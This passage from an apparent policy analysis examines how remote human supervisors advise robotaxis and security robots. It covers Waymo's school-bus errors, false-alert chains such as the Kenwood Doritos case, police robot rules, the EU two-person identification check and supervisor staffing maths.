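Waymo's recall report supports this reading. The company wrote that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions "remained fully functional" while its cars drove past stopped buses. A working car should brake for a child it can see, but a child can step out from behind a bus too late for the car to stop, much as the girl in Santa Monica ran out between two vehicles.

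According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an earlier case occurred in Atlanta in September 2025. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to the pupils who were getting off. It continued past the stop arm on the other side without a collision.

A robot that can refuse illegal advice needs a second check, which compares the supervisor's answer with other evidence, such as a map, a previous camera frame or the robot's own estimate. For example, if a supervisor tells a guide robot that a corridor is public but the robot's map marks it as restricted, the robot should stay where it is and send the case to the access-control office. The Austin car must have had some evidence of a loading bus, because it had stopped and asked about the signals. If its cameras had recorded red flashes a few seconds earlier, it could have treated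 "No" as a contradiction and asked again.

The robot should mostly reserve refusal for advice to move. A robot that refuses an order to stop is more dangerous than one that stops needlessly, so the robot should obey unless stopping there would clearly be worse, such as on a railway crossing.

### Questions that are harder to get wrong

Asking one thing at a time would remove the ambiguity in "No". The car could first ask what kind of vehicle it has stopped for, and then ask whether the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out, with "neither" and "cannot tell" as possible answers.

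When a question is about a flashing light, the robot should also send a few seconds of close-up video. The light is dark part of the time, so a still image can show an active signal as off. Waymo's supervisors can rewind video, but it is unclear whether the one in Michigan did. According to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), Waymo has since been working with the school district to test how the stop-arm lights look under different conditions.

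None of the seven letters mentions an "unsure" answer. Without one, a supervisor with a blurred picture has to guess or leave the car waiting. An "unsure" button only helps if pressing it keeps the robot still and passes the question to someone else. Supervisors also need to be able to press it without hurting their careers. Waymo measures its supervisors on correctness and handling time, and Motional also tracks how long each request takes. A supervisor who rewinds the video or admits doubt may look slow by these measures, even when that is the right thing to do.

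A second reviewer can catch a mistake, but how much this helps depends on what the robot already believed. Let *a* be the car's estimate, before it asks, that the signals are active, and let *e* be the supervisor's error rate. After she answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is

*ae* / (*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)).

Suppose that supervisors err on 2 per cent of these questions, whichever answer is correct:

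| Car's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

A car that always obeys the supervisor would drive on in all these cases. In the bottom row, it would drive on after one "No" even though the signals were still more likely to be on than off. If the operator allows a car to pass only when the chance of active signals is below 1 in 1,000, one "No" is never enough in this table, and two are enough only when the car's initial estimate was 50 per cent.

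The figures in the last column hold only if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both look at the same glare-filled picture, and the second repeats half of the first one's errors, the figure in the middle row rises from 0.4 per cent to about 9 per cent. The second reviewer should therefore see a different camera view or a later stretch of video, and should not know the first reviewer's answer.

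A robot needs much less evidence to justify staying put than moving. A car stopped for a school bus can wait until it sees the stop arm fold, because the bus will finish loading and leave. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that any need to move can wait until the bus has closed its door and switched off its signals. A robot should require less evidence for moving when staying does harm. For example, a guide robot blocking a fire exit should move when one supervisor tells it to, provided its path is clear.

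The school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January and asked Waymo to stay off the roads on school-day mornings and afternoons while pupils were using the district's buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Under that limit, the cars would rarely have needed to ask a supervisor about a school bus. Koopman writes that Waymo declined. An airport could more easily accept such a limit, for example by keeping its guide robot out of a hall while school groups pass through.

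### Advice or a form of driving

Waymo describes its supervisors' work as advice, not control. It says the car always performs the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, braking and watching for hazards. May Mobility also says its supervisors have no access to the controls. Motional says it has no remote assistance "operators", only remote vehicle assistance.

In 2025 an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's programme, including whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. Waymo says the audit confirmed that it follows the industry consortium's best-practice document. Aurora, a member of the consortium, says it "led the charge" to create the definitions. The audit is good evidence that Waymo fits the industry's definition, but not that the definition is right.

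Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, because reading the light is a driver's task. He says a reported Waymo mishap involved a person doing this. Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that a supervisor's answer is "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer.

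He suggests that a car asking for help might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds. Level 2 means driver assistance, in which a human driver supervises the car throughout. The label fits badly because a Waymo supervisor answers one question, then moves on to the next car, and cannot brake if a child appears. Treating her as a Level 2 driver would give her duties she cannot carry out.

Koopman's comparison with the pedal is stronger. In Austin the car was stationary until the supervisor answered, and then it moved. Senator Markey's office also concludes from the case that supervisors have significant power over these vehicles. Whether an answer is advice depends less on who steers than on whether the robot can check the answer. A proposed path is only a suggestion if the car can detect that the path is blocked. But if the car can't otherwise tell whether a light is red and acts on whatever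 the supervisor says, she has made the decision.

Koopman says the important question is whether the robot and its supervisor are acceptably safe together. Companies could answer this question by publishing how often supervisors give wrong answers and how often the robot catches them, but none has done so.

### Licences and overseas staff

If supervisors make driving decisions, their knowledge of the road matters. About half of Waymo's supervisors work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with supervisors overseas. The other six companies require US licences, although Motional told the senator's office that a few of its supervisors cannot get one because of a physical disability.

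Waymo trains its overseas supervisors in local road rules and retrains all supervisors every six months. They must have good English and a clean driving record, and pass tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Only staff in the US handle collisions and contact with the police. Senator Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one, because traffic rules differ between countries.

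That criticism is fair when the answer depends on a rule. A supervisor deciding whether a car in Texas may pass a stopped bus needs to know Texas law. Seeing whether the bus's lights are flashing takes good eyesight and a clear picture, so the colour-vision test is probably more useful there than a licence. The senator's office asks whether the supervisor in the Austin case held a US licence. The NTSB has not said, but the supervisor was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff cannot explain that mistake.

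In a statement quoted in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, the senator also warned that hostile actors might physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Intruders could not use Waymo's ordinary tools to steer a car into a crowd, but they could send false answers, and in the Austin case one false answer got a stopped car moving. The same attack would work from an American office. Checking answers against other evidence would reduce the risk in both places.

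A driving licence shows very little about whether someone is qualified to supervise a guide or patrol robot. The supervisor of an airport guide robot needs to know which doors are restricted and who may collect a lost child, and a patrol robot's supervisor needs to know the building's rules on trespass. Employers could copy Waymo's practice of certifying people for each type of request, so that someone trained only to judge blocked corridors never receives a question about an intruder.

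### Who answers for a wrong reply

The supervisor who gives a wrong answer can share responsibility for it with the operator that runs the service and the manufacturer that designed the robot. In Austin, Waymo owned the car, supplied its driving software and ran the service. At an airport, different firms would often hold these roles, with a contractor employing the supervisor. Waymo's overseas supervisors also work through outside vendors.

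It is sensible to hold each party responsible for what it controlled. The supervisor is responsible for reading the question and looking properly at the screen. The operator is responsible for the supervisor's training, her workload and the pressure to answer quickly. The manufacturer is responsible for the wording of the question, the pictures that came with it and the robot's checks on the answer.

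The manufacturer and the operator also share responsibility for errors they could have predicted. If a fleet sends its supervisors 1,000 bus questions a year and they get 2 per cent wrong, the operator should expect about 20 wrong answers. Each is a supervisor's mistake, but if the design turns all 20 into illegal manoeuvres, the manufacturer chose that design and the operator accepts it by keeping the fleet on the road.

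The supervisor may still get the blame. Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over the outcome, and that this protects the technology and its makers.

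Press coverage of the Austin case supports her argument. Two days after NTSB released its preliminary findings, School Bus Fleet reported in a headline that the agency had determined the cause was human error, although NTSB had not determined a cause. The headline reduced the explanation to one supervisor's "No" and left out the ambiguous question and the car's failure to check the answer.

Even on Elish's argument, a supervisor who answers without looking has done wrong, however badly the screen is designed. But a company's response to an error can hide or reveal the design's part in it. Waymo decertifies supervisors at once for mistakes and retrains them before they return. May Mobility counsels them, and dismisses them if the problem continues or is serious enough. Aurora says it investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures. If a company corrects only the supervisor,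 the next supervisor will face the same confusing question.

The official bodies in this case don't focus only on the individual. NHTSA can press for a recall, which makes the manufacturer fix its software, and NTSB usually addresses its nonbinding recommendations to several parties. California's notices of noncompliance also go to the manufacturer. Local law and the contracts between the companies, not these actions, would determine who pays if a child were hurt after a wrong answer.

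### What a session record has to show

In the Austin case, NTSB has published the question, the answer and the supervisor's location. Dividing responsibility fairly would take a much fuller record:

| Item in the record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The exact video on the supervisor's screen, with times | Whether the flashing lights were visible |
| The possible answers, and whether the supervisor rewound or zoomed | Whether the supervisor had to guess, or did not look closely |
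| The supervisor's certification and number of recent requests | Whether the operator assigned the right person and left enough time |
| The robot's own estimate before it asked | Whether the robot had evidence against the answer |
| Each check the robot ran on the answer, and the result | Whether it could have refused |

The companies keep some of this information. Zoox records everything its supervisors send, and Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week. May Mobility does not keep the raw data its cars streamed to supervisors. Its screen recordings may show what a supervisor saw, but not whether a clearer picture was available. None of the letters mentions saving the robot's own estimate, which matters most for deciding whether it should have refused.

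With a full record, an investigator could replay the request to other trained supervisors without telling them what happened. If many of them also answered "No", the fault would lie mainly with the question or the picture. If they all answered correctly, the original supervisor would more likely be at fault. The test would need enough people, because ten correct answers out of ten would still be compatible with a true error rate of about one in four, and 30 out of 30 with a rate of about one in ten. Waymo already trains supervisors on recordings of real events, so such a test should be feasible.

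The details also matter because similar incidents can have different causes. A commentator named Riggs, who looked into earlier Austin cases, told KQED that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. Outsiders cannot judge who was at fault without the records.

They also can't rely on the operator's records alone, because a wrong answer may look like a routine success in the log if the supervisor replied, the car moved and nothing hit it. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports in Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation. Guide and patrol robots usually work in buildings that already have cameras. If the building's owner keeps that footage separately from the robot company's logs, someone can check a sample of the supervisors' answers against what was there.

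## Checking alerts from security robots before anyone acts

A robotaxi's request for guidance usually goes to one supervisor, who replies directly to the car. A patrol robot's alert can go to a remote specialist, then to a guard in the building, then to the police, and the decisions become more serious along the way. The specialist decides whether a blurred shape is a person, and the police may decide whether to handcuff that person.

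### From the sensor to the police

Two American makers of patrol robots describe what their remote staff do with an alert. Both accounts are undated and promotional, and neither gives an error rate.

Cobalt Robotics' *How can I trust Cobalt's Security Specialists to elevate the human judgment* describes two kinds of supervisor for the company's indoor robots. Pilots check that each robot keeps to its patrol schedule, and guide it past unexpected obstacles after confirming that the area is safe. Event analysts check the labels that the robot's software assigns to what it finds. If a scene does not meet the site's criteria, the analyst passes it to the customer's security centre or facilities team. A minor matter might go into a daily report, while a critical one can justify a phone call.

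Knightscope, which makes the outdoor robots in the Huntington Park case below, sells a monitoring service to sites that have nobody to watch for alerts. When an alert arrives, an operator checks the robot's live cameras to judge whether it is valid. The operator can halt the patrol, sound an alarm, play a message or talk live to the person at the scene. Knightscope and the customer draw up "post orders" that list whom the operator should contact for each type of incident, which can include the emergency services if a crime is under way.

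Cobalt says its specialist informs the customer, whose staff presumably decide whether to call the police. Knightscope's operator may call the police directly, so nobody on site has to check first. This may be the only option for a car park with no guard, but the police then rely on one person who has seen the scene only on a screen.

The first two rows of this table are based on the companies' accounts. The other two are based on the usual powers of guards and police, which vary by country.

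| Link | Can decide | Leaves to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Whether a sensor reading matches an alert category | Whether the alert is correct |
| Remote specialist | Whether the alert is correct, and whom to contact under the post orders | Whether an unknown person has permission to be there |
| Site guard | Whether to go and look, and whether to ask someone to leave | Most searches and arrests |
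| Police | Whether to stop, search or arrest someone | Whether the owner wants the person on the site |

For example, a robot might send an alert because somebody is in a locked server room at 2 a.m. A specialist sees a man with a laptop on the live video and asks him, through the robot's speaker, who he is. The customer's security centre finds no record of a visit, so a guard walks over and asks him to leave. If he refuses, the guard calls the police. Each person in the chain should pass on what they saw and what they still don't know. A report of "man with a laptop, no weapon visible, won't leave" should bring a calmer response than "intruder in the server room".

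Some alerts are much easier to check than others. Knightscope's list of alerts includes unusual heat, people in areas where they shouldn't be at that hour, badly parked cars, wanted number plates, suspicious electronic devices and the faces of banned people. A specialist can often confirm a fire on video within seconds. A number-plate match is harder to check, because the robot may have read the plate correctly while someone other than the owner was driving.

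### Why a good detector sends mostly false alerts

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 observations and 10 of them show a real threat. Its detector catches 95 per cent of real threats and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else.

- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8
- Share of alerts that are correct: 9.5 / 209.3 = 4.5 per cent

More than 19 alerts in 20 are false, even though the detector is right about 98 per cent of observations. Harmless scenes outnumber threats 999 to 1, so a small error rate on harmless scenes produces far more alerts than the threats do.

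| Situation | Correct alerts | All alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 9.5 | 209 | 4.5% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 9.5 | 29 | 32% |
| 1,000 observations in 10,000 are real, instead of 10 | 950 | 1,130 | 84% |

The last row uses the same detector as the first. It might describe a robot that looks for unlocked doors where one in ten is unlocked. A manufacturer's accuracy figure therefore means little until the buyer knows how common the problem is on her site. Guns in a school and intruders in an office, for example, are rare.

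Human checks make alerts much more reliable. Suppose a remote specialist passes on 95 per cent of the correct alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones. About 9 correct and 10 false alerts then reach the guard, so nearly half are correct. If the guard filters them equally well, the police receive 8.6 correct alerts and 0.5 false ones.

These checks also screen out some real threats. The police now hear about only 8.6 of the 10, because the detector missed half a threat on average and the two people wrongly dismissed almost one more. Checking also takes time, but a site can save some of it by letting the guard start walking while the specialist is still looking at the video.

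These figures assume that the specialist and the guard make unrelated mistakes, so the guard should go to the room instead of judging from the specialist's screenshot.

Real figures are available from Baltimore County, Maryland, where public schools use Omnilert software to search for guns in images from fixed cameras rather than robots. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the state's inspector general for education found that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 alerts and fewer than four calls.

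Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A teacher may need to deal with a realistic toy gun even when nobody needs to call the police. A lawsuit over the Kenwood case, discussed next, therefore overstates the share of false positives when it cites the inspector general's investigation to claim that they made up more than 99 per cent of alerts. Still, so few alerts led to a police call that an alert alone is a very poor reason to send armed officers.

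The figures also leave out guns that the software never flagged. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the gunman's weapon before he fired. No court has established this. The alert log does not show what the software missed, so it is not enough to resolve the question. A patrol robot's owner can test for misses by staging a threat, such as by sending a colleague through a closed area at night.

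### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The school's cameras used Omnilert's software. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
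| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a member of the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen says several officers pointed guns at him. They handcuffed and searched him, and found an empty Doritos bag. He and three friends filed the lawsuit on 17 November 2026. They allege that officers ordered all four of them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

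People checked this alert twice before the principal saw a problem. Omnilert's staff looked at the image and forwarded it. A company spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the object still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Allen, whom the police showed the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general said the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand as well as the bag. According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90 per cent probability of a firearm. The district's reviewers then correctly concluded within two minutes that there was no gun.

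The principal did not notice the cancellation at first. She had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation text, The Banner reports. The principal said she noticed it only after the police told her the grounds were clear.

The district's rules gave the principal no part in the decision. Baltimore County Public Schools says that principals receive alerts "for awareness purposes" and that only its safety department may validate an alert and notify the police. But the district's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by telling the resource officer, then clarified that administrators should contact the central security office. If the spokeswoman was unsure of the rule, a principal who thinks she is looking at a gun is unlikely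 to remember it. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but the inspector general could not verify this because the district had no attendance records.

The police could also have caught the mistake. Ten people in the police department had received the notification, and one member of the department had helped to cancel it. The officers did not learn this in time. They were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which mentioned neither the software nor the cancellation. The inspector general found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

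The district responded mainly with more training, and the inspector general also recommended training twice a year. The inspector general's other recommendations address the cause more directly. They are to review how many people receive alerts, and to have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Ideally, a cancellation should change the alert itself, so that anyone who opens the link sees "cancelled" across the picture.

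Even that would not have been enough if, as the lawsuit alleges, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot, because a screenshot doesn't update. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* proposes logging every cancellation automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. It also proposes that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, and that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. The committee represents the four teenagers, so it isn't neutral, but its proposals would work equally well for patrol robots if each alert had a number that a dispatcher could look up.

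Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. Stoddard says his district has had no false positives, but he presumably doesn't count toy weapons as errors, since he also describes contacting parents about them. Sending alerts to fewer people makes a cancelled alert less likely to spread, but a real alert may go unseen if the security team is busy, so a small team needs a backup that takes over after a set time.

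Allen's family believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general found none in the software, which responds to objects and movement and does not consider a person's race. But software can wrongly flag one group more often without receiving race as an input, and press accounts of the finding mention no comparison of false-alert rates between groups. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called anyone about white students, a question that testing the software could not answer.

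### The emergency button in Huntington Park

In 2019 the police department of Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, was leasing a Knightscope robot to patrol a park. The robot was about five feet tall and had an emergency button and the word "POLICE" on its body. NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) describes what happened when a fight broke out in the car park.

Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed the button several times, but the robot told her to step out of the way. She crouched in front of its camera in case it needed to see her face, but that didn't help either. Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, dialled 911. The robot continued along its route, pausing now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean. About 15 minutes after the 911 call, when the fight had ended, an ambulance crew wheeled out a woman with a bleeding head wound.

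The button did not connect to the police. Cosme Lozano, the police chief, told NBC News that calls and live video went to Knightscope, and that the department was still working out its procedures. It is unclear whether anyone at Knightscope received Guebara's call. Either way, there was no link between the company and the city's dispatch centre, so nobody who could send an officer knew she was asking for one.

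Lozano said that this was why the department wasn't advertising the feature. But a button on a machine marked "POLICE" suggests that pressing it will bring help, and the park had no sign to correct that impression. Another visitor asked the reporter, "Should I still call 911?" A Knightscope executive confirmed that public uncertainty about the robots' abilities is part of how they deter crime. That uncertainty may deter a thief, but it is dangerous for someone who needs help and may waste the first minutes of an emergency pressing a button that does nothing.

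The case is seven years old, and Knightscope's arrangements may have changed. Knightscope now lists calls from the robot's talk button among the alerts its monitoring staff handle, but it offers this service to customers who cannot respond to alerts themselves. Other customers presumably have to use their own staff to answer the calls. Before a robot goes on patrol, its owner should press the button at noon and at 3 a.m. and see who answers. Until someone answers, the button should be covered, with a sign telling people to phone the emergency number.

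The robot could also have helped by stopping. A person pressing an emergency button is better evidence of trouble than most of its sensors can provide, so there was little reason to continue the patrol. False alarms are much less of a danger here, because a specialist can ask the caller what is wrong.

### Four decisions for people

Four decisions in security work cross a legal threshold: using force, detaining someone, searching someone or their property, and acting on an identification. A person must therefore make them, however certain the robot is of the facts. In an airport or office, the owner can forbid all four when writing the robot's scope.

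The New York City Police Department policy *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), updated on 4 February, requires a trained operator at the scene to manually direct the movement of the department's tactical robots, including the four-legged Digidog. The robots are for emergencies such as hostage-taking, barricaded suspects and hazardous materials. The department prohibits their use for routine patrol, surveillance, traffic enforcement and crowd control.

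The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, allows robots more autonomy in the recommendations it has drafted for lawmakers. It accepts that a robot may avoid obstacles by itself, but it wants human operators to decide where the robot patrols and how it interacts with people.

| Decision | NYPD policy | Policing Project recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Force | No weapons and no offensive or enforcement actions | Lawmakers, not police departments, define the permitted uses |
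| Detention | No immobilising of a suspect or vehicle | A human operator decides how the robot interacts with people |
| Search | In emergencies, without a court's authorisation | Only for purposes that regulation specifies |
| Identification | No facial recognition or other biometrics | Regulation specifies which analysis tools police may use |

The Policing Project and NYPD differ most over records. The Policing Project recommends that software log every operator's command automatically, and that departments disclose the purpose and outcome of each deployment. NYPD logs the date, time, place, purpose, operator and authorising officer, but keeps none of the robot's video or sound. This protects the privacy of people whose homes a robot enters, but leaves no robot footage to check if a suspect complains about what the operator did.

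The Policing Project also recommends that only human operators hold two-way conversations through a police robot, and that they begin by giving their name and agency. General announcements are exempt. Hangzhou's traffic robots fall between the two, since they address a particular rider but don't hold a conversation. Under a strict reading of the recommendation on human control, an officer would have to approve each reminder, which would be impractical for a robot that issues one every minute and a half. Having officers approve the wording and the conditions in advance would be more sensible.

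On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would work. Only a few senior officers could have authorised it. The police said they had no plans to fit robots with guns, but that a robot might carry explosives. After a week of protest the board reversed itself, also by 8 votes to 3. It barred robots from using deadly force and sent the question back to a committee.

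A person would also have controlled the robot and made the decision to kill under the first version. That did not satisfy the opponents, who objected to giving the police this option at all. New York's ban on weapons avoids the problem because it leaves an operator under pressure with no weapon on the robot to misuse.

None of these police rules binds a private company that uses a patrol robot. For example, the police department's ban on facial recognition doesn't determine what a shopping centre owner in New York may do with her own robot.

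### Two people to confirm an identity

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act has a specific rule for remote biometric identification by both private users and public bodies. This means recognising people at a distance, typically without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The rule does not cover checking an employee's face against her own badge at a door.

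Under the rule, an organisation may not act or make a decision based on the system's identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the act's preamble, they may come from different organisations, one of them may be the person operating the system, and an automatic log of their separate checks can be enough.

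Suppose a patrol robot in a shopping centre matches a visitor's face to a list of banned shoplifters. A remote specialist compares the two pictures and confirms the match. A second qualified person, who might be the guard, must then make their own comparison before the guard can ask the visitor to leave on that basis. If the second person disagrees, nobody may act on the match.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force cannot decide this for itself during an operation, and a private security company does not qualify for the exception merely because it is looking for thieves. Since February 2025, the act has also prohibited police from using live remote identification in public spaces, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist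 attack.

The two-person rule does not apply until 2 December 2027. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it from 2 August 2026, along with the other requirements for this category of high-risk system. Operators who plan to use facial recognition before the rule applies would be wise to follow it anyway, though data-protection law may forbid such use altogether.

A second person who reviews a robot's alert adds little if she sees the first reviewer's answer and repeats the same mistakes. The software should therefore hide that answer until she has given her own.

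The two-person check in Article 14(5) would not have helped at Kenwood. It would not cover Omnilert, which detects objects rather than identifying people, and three officials had already agreed that there was no gun. Such a check protects the public only if everyone who handles the alert afterwards learns the result.

### Force from a distance

Supporters of police robots argue that distance should reduce violence. An officer who enters a room with an armed man may shoot because she fears for her life. If she sends in a robot and watches from the street, the man can at worst damage a machine, and she has time to talk. The NYPD describes its robots as helping to de-escalate situations without endangering officers. American constitutional law partly supports this argument, because courts judge police force partly by whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others. A remote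 officer can't claim she was in danger herself, although a hostage might have been.

Critics, including civil-liberties groups that opposed San Francisco's first vote, expect the opposite. Danger to officers is one thing that keeps police from starting confrontations. If force carries no risk for them, they may use it sooner and in cases they would once have waited out. A remote officer also sees less clearly, since a camera can miss a hand signal or make a phone look like a weapon.

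In the best-known American case, in July 2016, Dallas police negotiated for hours with a gunman who had murdered five officers, then killed him by detonating explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. Supporters say the robot spared officers from walking into his line of fire. Critics ask why the police could not have kept waiting, since the robot had allowed officers to stay out of the line of fire.

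Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different numbers. Suppose that police handle 100 standoffs a year without robots and use force in 10. With robots, they intervene in 400 incidents and use force in 20. The rate of force has halved, from 10 to 5 per cent, but the number of incidents involving force has doubled. A city that wants to know what its robots are doing has to publish the number of deployments as well as the outcome of each one.

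Unarmed patrol robots raise a milder version of the same problem. The specialists who check their alerts may be hundreds of miles away and cannot hurt anybody directly, but they can call armed police. A specialist could lose her job for missing an intruder but loses only a few minutes by making an unnecessary call, and most of the risk of that call falls on the person in front of the camera. Employers could correct some of this imbalance by telling specialists how each police call ended and by treating a needless armed response as an error as serious as a missed threat.

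## How many robots one supervisor can support

A supervisor needs time to study an alert or a blocked lane properly, and the more robots she supervises, the less time she has for each one. Companies must pay a wage for every extra supervisor, so they have a strong reason to give each one as many robots as she can handle.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working. If a robot runs unaided for time *T* and then needs handling time *H*, the usual estimate is

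fan-out = *T*/*H* + 1.

Suppose a guide robot works for 10 minutes between requests, and each request takes its supervisor 30 seconds. She can help 20 other robots while that one works, so she can support 21 in total.

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) makes a similar estimate for vehicles that need a supervisor whenever they merge onto a highway. If an 18-minute trip includes one merge that she supervises for a minute, supervision takes up about 5.6 per cent of the trip, so she can support 18 vehicles. Counting the many trips without a highway merge raises the figure to as many as 52, and the full range of estimates is 18 to 66.

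These numbers are upper limits, because the formula assumes that each robot asks for help just as the supervisor finishes with the last one. Real requests arrive unevenly. Two robots may ask in the same second after five quiet minutes, and the supervisor can't use those minutes to answer questions in advance. With 21 guide robots, she would have no spare time, so she could never catch up after requests overlapped.

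### How long a request waits

Utilisation is the share of the supervisors' time that requests take up. Let *r* be the number of requests per hour from the whole fleet, *H* the average handling time in hours and *n* the number of supervisors on duty. On average, the requests keep *m* = *rH* supervisors busy, and utilisation is *u* = *m*/*n*.

The Erlang C formula, which comes from the planning of telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a new request finds every supervisor busy. It compares the weight of all the situations in which somebody is free, *F*, with the weight of those in which nobody is, *B*:

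*F* = 1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!

*B* = (*m*ⁿ/*n*!) × 1/(1 − *u*)

chance of waiting = *B*/(*F* + *B*)

average wait = chance of waiting × *H*/(*n* − *m*)

As utilisation approaches 100 per cent, 1 − *u* approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The size of the team matters just as much. These are the average waits when a request takes 30 seconds to handle:

| Utilisation | 1 supervisor | 5 supervisors | 70 supervisors |
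|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 35 seconds | 2 seconds | Almost none |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 17 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 1 minute 45 seconds | 5 seconds |

In a team of 70 supervisors, someone is nearly always about to become free. An airport with one supervisor doesn't have that advantage, so it can't copy the ratio of a large robotaxi company. To keep the average wait to about 35 seconds, it can give its supervisor roughly 11 of the guide robots described above, rather than 21.

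The formula treats all supervisors as interchangeable, but Waymo sends each request only to someone certified for it. If only five of its 70 supervisors are certified for a type of request, those requests will wait about as long as they would with a team of five.

### When one cause makes many robots ask

Erlang C also assumes that robots request help independently of one another. The following example shows what happens when they don't. It uses Waymo's staff and fleet sizes from February 2026, but the request rates and handling time are invented.

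Seventy supervisors who take 30 seconds per request can answer 8,400 requests an hour. If 3,000 cars each ask for help 1.5 times an hour, their 4,500 requests keep the supervisors busy 54 per cent of the time, and about one request in 700,000 has to wait.

Then the traffic lights fail in one part of a city, and 800 of the cars start sending ten requests an hour each. That adds up to 8,000 requests an hour, and the other 2,200 cars send 3,300, for a total of 11,300. The supervisors fall behind by 2,900 requests an hour. After 30 minutes, 1,450 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about ten minutes.

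This simple calculation overstates the queue if a car cannot send a second request while it waits for an answer to its first. Stopped cars then add no new requests, so the delay levels off at about three minutes. Even so, around 420 cars would be stopped at any moment, many of them at junctions in the same few neighbourhoods.

Staffing based on averages fails here because it allows only for random variation. On an ordinary day in this example, about 38 supervisors are busy at once, and chance alone rarely moves that number by more than 12, so 70 supervisors are enough. But a power cut affects every car nearby at once, so their requests arrive together. Waymo plans its staffing from request rates by city and time of day, along with forecasts of trips and mileage. This data helps in planning for a busy Friday evening, but it is of little use in planning for a blackout larger than any the fleet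 has experienced.

Guide robots could do the same on a smaller scale. If a fire alarm makes 12 of them ask one supervisor what to do, and each answer takes her 30 seconds, the last robot waits five and a half minutes before she looks at its request.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

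Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases a car asked a supervisor to confirm that it could go, then waited at the junction for an answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations early in its deployment as a precaution, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

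The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) statements to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's passenger service, with city records from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the road |
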